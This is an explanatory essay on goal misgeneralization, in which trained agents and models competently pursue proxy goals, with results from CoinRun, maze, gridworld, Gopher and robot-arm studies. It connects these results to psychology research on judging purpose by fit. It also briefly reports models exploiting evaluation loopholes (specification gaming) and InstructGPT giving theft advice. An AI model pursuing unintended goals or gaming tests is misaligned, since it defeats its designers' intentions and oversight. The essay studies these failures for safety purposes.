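# Goal misgeneralization and the mistake of judging an AI system's goal by how well its behavior fits

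## What does it mean to judge an AI system's goal by how well its behavior fits?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the reward was correct. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to play these levels well, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, it generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

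In the training levels, the agent's behavior perfectly fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end. Anyone who had watched only those levels would have said the agent was after the coin.

### Reward, policy, training distribution and proxy

The CoinRun agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. After each move, the game returns a reward of 10 if the agent has reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what it observes (here, the pixels on the screen) into actions. The policy is encoded in a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. No one gives the agent a description of what it should want, and the reward shapes the policy only through situations that come up during training.

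Those situations make up the training distribution, and anything outside that range is "out of distribution". Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 program-generated levels, with layouts different enough that memorizing a few sequences of moves would not have worked. But they never varied the coin's position, which turned out to matter. A level with the coin halfway along was out of distribution for this agent, although it looks ordinary to a human player.

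The intended goal was to get the coin. Reaching the right-hand end of the level was a proxy, something that coincided with the intended goal during training but may not coincide with it later. On the training levels, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads right end up in the same place and collect the same 10 points. Telling them apart requires a separating case, a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior, such as a level where the coin has been moved.

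### Two failures that look similar

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using two rewards, the reward *R* that the agent was trained on and a different reward *R′*. It occurs when some aspect of the environment changes and the agent now earns little *R* because it still acts capably but appears to optimize *R′*. In CoinRun, the agent earns *R* by reaching the coin and would earn *R′* by moving right.

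The word "appearing" matters because it makes the definition about behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system and does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue one. Calling the right-hand end the agent's goal, in this sense, is a claim about what the agent does across a range of situations. It leaves open whether anything inside the network deserves the name "goal".

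Most systems that fail in new conditions simply stop doing anything sensible, rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order, in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while competently pursuing the wrong goal led to a large negative total. This is a good part of why people in AI safety worry about goal misgeneralization, since a more capable system can do more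 in pursuit of the wrong goal.

Can the line between the two failures be made exact? Langosco and colleagues try, by comparing two ways of accounting for a path *τ* that the system takes. One treats the system as an agent with some goal, the other as a device that follows a fixed rule of reaction:

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ* | *R*) *η*<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ* | *d*) *η*<sub>dev</sub>(*d*)

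The first line is the probability of the path if the system were pursuing a goal *R*, averaged over all the candidate goals, with each goal weighted by how plausible it was beforehand (*η*). The second line does the same for the candidate rules *d*. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the candidate goals than under the candidate rules.

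The researchers tested this on a grid of squares. One path went straight to the square where the goal used to be, ignoring where it now was, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. Another path came from a policy that had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else, and its probability was 0.067. The formula therefore separated the two failures as it should, but the test was easy because the researchers built the paths by hand to illustrate each type. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down.

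Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the *intended* task in the new setting, a condition that the formula leaves out. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would get the system to do that task well. If a CoinRun agent missed a coin on a high ledge because it had never learned to jump that far, its goal would not have caused the failure.

The other related failure is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a reward its designers wrote badly. Suppose the CoinRun designers had wanted the agent to get the coin but had rewarded it for distance covered to the right. The agent would run past a coin in the middle of the level, just as the real one did, but it would collect full reward. The real agent, as Langosco and colleagues point out, scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues attribute specification gaming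 to incorrect feedback, whereas in goal misgeneralization the feedback was correct but consistent with more than one goal.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is specification gaming, since the system is scoring well on a flawed test, so it would be a mistake to classify all unwanted AI behavior as goal misgeneralization.

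From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a model's goal misgeneralized or its training rewarded the bad behavior. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps its tuning had consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answer. That would make this goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and they may well have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model was doing what it had been rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The model's answer alone can't settle it, because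 the two explanations differ only over what happened in training.

### Fit and causal history

The statement that the agent runs right *in order to get the coin* is a teleological explanation, one that explains something by its purpose, function or goal. People often explain hearts, teapots and each other this way, but the grounds for these explanations can be quite different.

One ground for attributing a purpose to something is fit, meaning how well its form or behavior suits that purpose, whatever its origin. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, argue from a series of experiments that people rely on fit when they judge explanations that appeal to purpose. This is reasonable, because a close match between form and function is unlikely to be an accident, and checking for one takes far less work than finding out where the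 thing came from.

It is also fallible, as Liquin and Lombrozo's own examples show. Noses are very well suited to holding up spectacles, but they did not evolve to do so; rather, people shaped spectacles to suit noses. Earthworms' tunnels are a good shape for aerating the soil, and they do aerate it, but this is a by-product of the worms tunneling to find food and get out of the sun.

Both cases lack the right causal history, which is the other ground. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the best-known statement of it in 1976. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) uses a version in which a function F can explain a thing X exactly when X brings F about and X is there because it does so. Eyes meet both conditions, since seeing is a consequence of having eyes and animals have eyes because eyes result in seeing. The earthworm's tunnels meet only the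 first condition.

Wright calls the history that the condition requires a "consequence etiology", a causal process that is sensitive to the consequences of the changes it produces. No mind has to foresee those consequences. Natural selection qualifies, and so does operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats behavior that has brought it rewards. Reinforcement learning also appears to be a clear example.

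The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised February 2026) recounts that Christopher Boorse criticized the condition as too broad, and that many of Wright's successors adopted a narrower version that ties functions to natural selection. That version is of little use for trained networks, though some recent work widens it to cover traits that an organism keeps within its own lifetime because of what they do. Robert Cummins rejected the historical approach altogether. He held that a part's function is whatever it now contributes to the capacities of the larger system, however it got there. One can accept this about hearts and still need the history of the CoinRun agent, because the question is what the agent will do when conditions change, and its present contribution to finishing training levels is the same whichever goal it has.

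Wright also had a formula for behavior, which is closer to the case of an agent. Trusted (1987) gives it alongside his formula for functions in *Teleological Explanations*: an agent does B for the sake of G if and only if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. If B is running right and G is getting the coin, the first condition held on the training levels. The second also held in one sense, because if running right had not led to the coin, the agent would have received no reward for it and training would have produced a different policy. Yet once the coin has moved, the agent still runs right, even though doing so no longer leads to the coin.

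The agent is a harder case than the earthworm because reaching the coin played a large part in how it came to run right, whereas aerating the soil played no part in how worms came to tunnel. A history can therefore satisfy Wright's condition for the policy, as a product of training, and still leave it unclear what the agent itself is going for. Nissen (1983) raises a different objection to Wright's formula in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*. He denies that even intentional human action has a consequence etiology, and concludes that Wright cannot extend the idea from people to the behavior of anything else. If Nissen is right, "it was trained on reward for G" and "it acts for the sake of G" are different claims, and inferring one from the other requires an argument.

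An observer who judges by fit and has seen only the training levels will probably conclude that the agent's goal is the coin, because the game is visibly about the coin and the behavior always suits that goal. To correct this judgment, the observer would have to learn specific facts about the agent's training: where the coin was on each level, whether any level was a separating case, and what earned reward. Knowing the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to pick one rule over another when the training data allow both, would also help. Some of these facts would only lower the observer's confidence in the coin, and it is harder to say whether any would show that the agent was heading for the right-hand end.

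## What happened when trained agents were tested away from their training conditions?

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They built separating cases in four experiments, including CoinRun, using games adapted from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. In the main experiments, no agent had seen a separating case before the test.

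### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

The CoinRun agent did get some of the coins placed elsewhere in the level. An agent that only runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers measured how often such an agent would pick up a coin it could not see. The real agent picked up the coin more often than that, so the coin may still have had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, and apparently got the coin only when it was in their way.

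The first maze experiment replaces the coin with a piece of cheese and the running character with a mouse, which earns its reward by reaching the cheese. In training, each maze was newly generated, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner. Almost anyone who had watched the mouse solve one new maze after another in training would have said it was looking for the cheese.

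The description "it goes to the corner" is too simple for at least one closely related agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The network sometimes took one path and sometimes the other. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often, while a prediction from three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps.

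Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one. They also found eleven channels in the network (grids of numbers it computes from the image) that track the location of the cheese. Changing a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, was often enough to send the mouse to a spot they had chosen. So when the mouse runs to the corner, it is probably not because the network failed to detect the cheese.

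In the second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places, so location could not serve as a proxy. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). An onlooker during training could have correctly said that the agent was after the yellow line, but that description doesn't determine what the agent will do when no object is both yellow and a line. The reward doesn't determine this either, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems.

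Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents like this one pursue yellow things by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using only the red grid or only the green grid. In the original test, most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, which is consistent with a preference for shape, while others still chose the gem.

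The agents in each batch of 100 differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split mainly to an arbitrary choice of color channel. On plain black backgrounds, agents divided roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and this preference accounted for just over half of the variation in their choices between the red line and the yellow gem (*R*² = 0.56). Some other factor evidently mattered too, since one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

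The original images also had a flaw. Shrinking each picture to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent showed the same preference for the gem after the researchers fixed this, so visibility can't be the whole explanation, but it may partly account for the 89% figure.

In Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, more than 100 maze agents learned to reach objects of various colors and shapes, then had to choose between pairs of mostly unfamiliar objects. Shape tended to matter more than color. Brown and Young also gave each object a single score for each agent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The training reward did not constrain how agents ranked such pairs, so the consistency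 of their choices came from something else. This consistency supports describing such agents as having preferences, though a description based on one pair of objects can easily mispredict the choice in another.

In the last of the four experiments, the proxy is a means to the intended goal. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it, and opens a chest by touching it while carrying a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest brings a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key, and an onlooker would have said that the agent collected keys *in order to* open chests.

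At test time, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio of keys to chests, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

This is usually a milder failure than running past the coin, since an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest loses only time. The proxy is also vaguer. Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest the agent may have learned it because keys are a less sparse target than the reward, which arrives only when a key reaches a chest.

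### Two proxies in one network

Langosco and colleagues propose one proxy goal for each experiment but acknowledge that others could explain the same behavior. The CoinRun agent, for instance, might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. Moving the coin separates it from both the wall and the right-hand end, but the wall is still at that end, so the test can't distinguish between those two goals.

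The researchers therefore made the end wall permeable. If the agent was heading for the wall, it should stop there or come back after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

They then tested the critic, the part of the CoinRun network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor, or policy, chooses the moves, and training uses the critic's estimates to improve it. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a second analysis, which traced the estimates back to individual pixels, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although the coin may still have had some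 effect.

In a typical level with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training, but the actor kept moving right. The trained system therefore contained two proxies, "move right" in the actor and "be at the wall" in the critic, and neither was the intended goal.

This result complicates attempts to learn an agent's goal by looking inside it. The critic's output is the most obvious place to look for what the agent "values", but an observer who relied on it would have wrongly predicted all 114 times that the agent would stay at the wall. The actor's proxy predicts the behavior because the actor picks the moves. However, "move right" is only the best of the descriptions that the researchers compared. An agent that goes right whenever the way is clear, without any destination, would also pass through the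 wall, and the researchers' formal test for goal-directedness did not cover CoinRun.

### Partners, shields, trees and needless questions

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in a wider range of systems. Their most persuasive example is an agent that follows a partner around colored spheres, partly because another team built it and nobody designed it to fail. Its reward depended only on the spheres it visited itself. During training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent continued in the correct order from memory. An onlooker could reasonably have taken this as proof that the agent's goal was to visit the spheres in the correct order, not to follow the partner.

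In the test, Shah and colleagues kept the misleading partner present for the whole episode and averaged the agent's score over 100 randomly generated worlds. The agent had earned no reward for following the partner, but its training included a side task of predicting where the partner was. This may be relevant, because the task would have encouraged the network to keep track of the partner.

In the monster gridworld, one of the simpler examples, an agent on a 14 × 14 grid gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Each episode begins with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Shah and colleagues trained one set of agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25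 steps, so collecting shields is a good strategy throughout training.

Later in the long episodes, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields worthless. They kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, though they didn't ignore apples altogether. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal somewhere between wanting shields always and wanting them only when there are monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, long enough to experience a grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

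The short-episode agents had received points for apples and never for shields, so their training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But a policy that went after shields too much still scored well in training.

In the tree gridworld, an agent gains a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With *n* trees left out of a maximum of 10, the probability that a new one appears is

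*r* = max(10<sup>−6</sup>, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11))

The trees' growth rate is about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. The agent keeps learning in a world that never resets, so there is no separate test. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward, and its behavior fit both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". As its skill grew, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and a long period of almost no reward followed. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

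It is unclear whether the agent had learned a wrong goal or just hadn't finished learning. But the result shows that a case where the intended goal and another goal lead to different behavior can arise without anyone changing the environment. The agent's own competence produced one here, as it did when the agents in the other gridworld killed off the monsters.

Shah and colleagues also gave an example without reinforcement learning, using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking the user for the value of each unknown. They then tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there were one, two or three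 unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it answered 8. According to the prompt, the computer provides the value once it knows all the variables, but in all ten examples it asked questions before answering.

The same thing can happen without a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight by adding up cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight, and it looks for weights that reproduce the choices. Suppose the customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, meaning she dislikes all three. She picks a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop daytime flight costing 8. By her own weights, the three flights score −10, −12 and −13.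 With weights of +1, −5 and +2, they score 9, 1 and 3, so the choice is the same. An assistant that learned those weights would match her past bookings and then start choosing expensive night flights.

Shah and colleagues interpret some well-known errors in image recognition in this way too, such as a classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Here are the main cases side by side:

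| Case | Intended goal | Proxy | Separating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Move right | Coin away from the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Reach the upper right corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Maze with yellow line | Reach the line (if designers wanted lines) | Reach the yellow object | Red line and yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | More keys than chests |
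| Colored spheres | Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Partner takes a wrong order |
| Monster gridworld | Get apples and avoid monsters | Get apples and shields | No monsters left |
| Tree gridworld | Chop sustainably | Chop as fast as possible | Few trees left |
| Gopher | Ask only what is needed | Ask at least once, then answer | No unknowns |

These cases show that the failure can happen, but not how often. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, since they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

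The same limit applies to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), a more recent demonstration with a small language model. The researchers first trained the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers, using only questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but it refused them when they were labeled B because it was now imitating Alice nearly every time. The researchers built the model to behave this way, and they note that it may not closely resemble failures that arise naturally.

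### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Better evidence about larger systems comes from robotics, where researchers have found the failure in models that were not designed to demonstrate it. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Developers train these models on recorded demonstrations, and many report results on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The best models succeed on well over 90% of these tasks, so an observer would conclude that they find the object they are told to fetch.

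In LIBERO, the test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm fetched the salad dressing anyway. Moving the objects reduced the success rate to zero or nearly zero in many of their tests, although the strongest model, π0.5, still achieved 38% on one group of tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models asked for a different object in a familiar scene tended to carry out the scene's original task.

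These models may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, or they may have just memorized movements. Zhou and colleagues favor memorization, but the most informative study so far, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), points to a more complicated answer. It tested six models and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, five of the models reached almost exclusively for the place where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, found the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, but it too usually went to the old place.

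That test does not distinguish between two proxies, because the old place could be where the *scene's* usual task happens or where the *named object* usually is. Zhang and colleagues separated them by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object in it. Three of the models went to the location of the scene's original task. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training. Models that had failed in the same way on the earlier test had therefore been relying on different proxies.

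Inside π0.5, information from the instruction can reach the arm's movements through the parts of the network that process the image, or directly. The researchers then blocked one pathway at a time and counted reaches for the moved object, using a stricter rule that excluded reaches another shortcut could explain. The unaltered model scored 29 out of 200. Blocking the image pathway lowered the score to 0, and blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. So the network locates the moved object and this influences the arm, but the direct pathway usually overrides that influence and sends the arm to the old place.

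Like the actor and critic in CoinRun, the two pathways in π0.5 can favor different behavior, but in π0.5 one of them serves the intended goal. The conflict doesn't show in the original scenes because both pathways lead to the same spot. Even with the direct pathway blocked, the model reached the object in those scenes in 199 of 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues observe that success in training puts little pressure on a model to distinguish finding an object from recalling where it usually is.

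They also used the two pathways to correct the model while it was running. If *v* is the movement that the model predicts, *v*<sub>g</sub> the part that disappears when they block the image pathway, and *v*<sub>d</sub> the part that disappears when they block the direct one, the corrected movement is

*ṽ* = *v* + 5*v*<sub>g</sub> − *v*<sub>d</sub>

This raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training on the grocery-fetching tasks, where moving the objects apart from their names was most revealing. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

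Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task, and the correction helps show whether it is. π0.5 evidently was capable of reaching the milk carton in its new position, since it never did so unaided but succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts with the correction. The correction made no improvement with the barbecue sauce, and the network showed little sign of linking the name to the bottle. The arm's mistake looks the same in both cases, but only the milk result gives good reason to say that the model could have done what its designers wanted. These models also learned from demonstrations rather than reward, so only Shah and colleagues' broader definition can cover them.

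## Why do people treat a good fit as evidence of purpose?

The aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, has a long and unusually thin middle finger. It taps along logs to find grubs and pulls them out with this finger. According to a local legend, it also gets into houses and uses the finger to kill people in their sleep. Liquin and Lombrozo open their paper with this story and note that both accounts explain the finger by a function. The finger looks well suited to either function, much as running right suits both "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end".

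People tend to settle on a purpose, though, rather than leave the question open. Psychologists have learned a fair amount about how they do this, mostly by asking people about animals, tools and landscapes rather than machines that learn.

### What a function does to an explanation

If people judge an explanation by its fit, they should give less thought to how the thing came about. Liquin and Lombrozo tested this and two related predictions in five experiments with 852 people in the United States. In the first, 201 people each read one explanation of why an invented animal had some feature, such as why "yugrens" have large paws. Every explanation used natural selection, but some gave much more detail about the process, and half also mentioned a function (large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground). People found the more detailed explanations more satisfying when no function was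 mentioned, but the amount of detail made no statistically significant difference when one was.

Ratings were already near 6 out of 7 when the explanation mentioned a function, so extra detail may have had little room to raise them. The next experiment avoided this problem by asking 178 people to compare two explanations on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant a strong preference for the more detailed one. Adding a function to both explanations reduced the preference for detail by 1.8 points. An extra sentence about gradual change in the population made no significant difference. Even the statement that thick fur "serves an important function" for the animal, without naming the function, reduced the preference by about 1.1 points.

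Liquin and Lombrozo checked whether the function simply implied the missing detail, since anyone who hears that large paws help with balance can guess how selection favored them. They used explanations about the genes and proteins that make the paws grow, which nobody could guess from the function. The average preference for the more detailed explanation was 0.92 without a function and 0.02 with one. So a function seems to make people care less about the mechanism even when they can't fill it in. If the same is true of trained agents, someone satisfied that the CoinRun agent is after the coin will be less curious about its training, which is where they would find reasons to doubt that goal.

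The third experiment tested whether people were judging fit, which these results don't yet show. In it, 161 people compared explanations whose functions suited a feature well or badly. Thick fur, for example, was said either to keep the animal warm or to help it spot prey in dim light. People who read about functions rated the fit and five other cues: how good it is to have the feature, how good it is to perform the function, and how much the function matters for survival, reproduction and attracting mates. Fit predicted their preferences better than any other cue. Each one-point advantage in fit went with a 0.28-point increase in preference for that explanation. But fit accounted for only 23% of the variation in preferences, and its lead over how good it is to have the feature held up in only 66% of random resamples of the data.

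The fourth experiment replaced the features with nonsense. People read, for instance, that an animal's "dorastic mintels" help it blend in with its surroundings. Their ratings of the fit still predicted which explanation they preferred. The researchers then shuffled the ratings among people who had judged the same item. The link between fit and preference remained for real features, which means that people broadly agreed about which features suited which functions, but it disappeared for nonsense features. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that each person had imagined a feature that would suit the function, which would mean that people supply some of the fit they perceive.

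### Promiscuous and selective teleology

The psychologist Deborah Kelemen calls her broader account of why purposes appeal to people "promiscuous teleology". On her view, children first learn about purposes from people's intentional actions and then extend them to nearly everything, concluding, for example, that mountains are tall because they are for climbing. In *Why are rocks pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) had children choose between a physical explanation of a rock's shape (little bits of stuff piled up) and a purpose (to keep animals from sitting on it). The children favored purposes for rocks as well as for living things, whereas adults accepted them only for artifacts and parts of animals. When Kelemen described the physical process to children before they chose, only the fourth graders shifted away from purposes at all.

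Age alone doesn't seem to be enough to make adults more selective about explanations by purpose, and schooling may also matter. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Romani adults in Romania. Liquin and Lombrozo cite the study as evidence that unwarranted explanations by purpose are quite common among adults without a Western education.

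Education may not remove the tendency either. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, asked undergraduates to judge, at different speeds, whether explanations were correct. Under time pressure, the students accepted more unwarranted explanations based on purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life", but made no more mistakes than usual on physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), as described by Liquin and Lombrozo, found the same pattern in professional physical scientists. Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that explaining things by purpose is a default that persists into adulthood.

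The opposing view is that people explain things by their purpose selectively, when someone designed them or they look designed. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018) describe some of the evidence in *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*. Adults who accept that earthworms tunnel to aerate the soil still reject the idea that cars have horns to illuminate dark roads, even when they have to answer quickly. Children sometimes ask what an artifact is for, but in one study they never asked this about an animal.

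Lombrozo and colleagues also taught 60 preschool children about an invented planet. Some heard purposes for its dark caves and bright stars, some heard mechanisms, and some heard no explanation. The children learned both kinds of explanation equally well and were equally good at extending them to new things. If purpose were the default kind of explanation, one might expect them to have learned the purposes more easily.

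If people judge purposes by fit, both sets of findings make sense. Tunnels are good for aerating soil and horns are no good for lighting roads, so people accept the first explanation and reject the second, although both are false. Liquin and Lombrozo tested this idea in their fifth experiment, which closely followed the 2013 study. They asked 171 people to mark 100 statements true or false. Thirty of the statements were unwarranted explanations by purpose, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Some people had 4.2 seconds for each statement and others had no time limit. On average, people accepted 52% of the unwarranted explanations, compared with 47% among members of the public in the 2013 study.

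Afterwards, they rated on a 7-point scale how well each thing suited its supposed purpose. Liquin and Lombrozo related these ratings to the earlier answers with a model of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × fit

Here *p* is the probability that a person accepts a statement, *a* is a baseline that varies with the person and the statement, and *b* measures how much the fit matters. The quantity inside the logarithm is the odds of acceptance. The estimate of *b* was 0.49 with a time limit and 0.72 without one, so each extra point of fit multiplied the odds by about 1.6 and 2.1 respectively. Someone with an even chance of accepting a statement would have a 62% chance if the fit were one point higher and time were short, and a 67% chance if there were no hurry. (The paper describes these effects as increases of 163% and 206% in the probability of acceptance, which is a mistake. Multiplying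 the odds by 1.63 raises them by 63%.)

Surprisingly, fit mattered more when people had plenty of time. If fit were only a quick first impression, reflection should weaken its influence. Liquin and Lombrozo warn that hurried answers may just be noisier, which would hide part of fit's effect in those answers. Still, the results show no sign that people stop relying on fit when they have time to think, and I would not expect an observer of a trained agent to do better merely by watching for longer.

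The experiment gives less support to the idea of a default. Time pressure multiplied the odds of accepting an unwarranted purpose by about 1.7, but it also raised the error rate on the other statements from 10% to 20%, and its effect on purposes was no larger than its effect on those statements. This conflicts with Kelemen's results, though not decisively, because the people in this experiment had less practice and no breaks, and the 2013 study had excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the other statements wrong.

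People rated the fit after judging the explanations, so accepting a purpose may have raised their ratings of fit, rather than the other way round. Liquin and Lombrozo doubt this for two reasons. Time pressure changed people's judgments of the explanations but not their later ratings of fit. People can also see a good fit when an explanation wrongly treats an effect as a purpose. They rated the fit between particle collisions and chemical reactions 5.97 out of 7 on average, although particles don't collide *in order to* produce reactions.

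### What happens when people know the history

In these experiments, people had to rely on what they already knew about where a thing came from. Lombrozo and Carey instead gave people this information in short stories about something acquiring a useful feature, and varied how it acquired the feature. In one set of stories, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves, and large caves produce an audible echo that the tourists enjoy. Lombrozo and Carey always asked why Sally's caves are large, and one of the possible answers was "because larger caves produce audible echoes".

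| History | What happens in the cave story | Accepted the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sally enlarges the caves to make the echoes louder | 86% |
| Unintended, but shaped by the effect | Sally notices that large caves are popular, without knowing why, and enlarges them all | 50% |
| Accident | Sally enlarges the caves by mistake while making them safer | 17% |

The participants were 36 Harvard undergraduates, and each percentage combines the cave story with similar stories about artifacts and parts of animals. The subject of the story made no significant difference. Large caves produce echoes in all three versions of the cave story, so the fit is the same, but acceptance fell from 86% to 17%. People do correct a judgment based on fit when they learn that the effect had nothing to do with how the thing came about.

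This is compatible with the finding that a function makes people less interested in mechanism, though the two seem to conflict. People may be content not to know how a function shaped something and still care whether it did. The extra detail about yugrens only filled in a story in which the function already had a causal role, while the accident story removes the function from the causal history.

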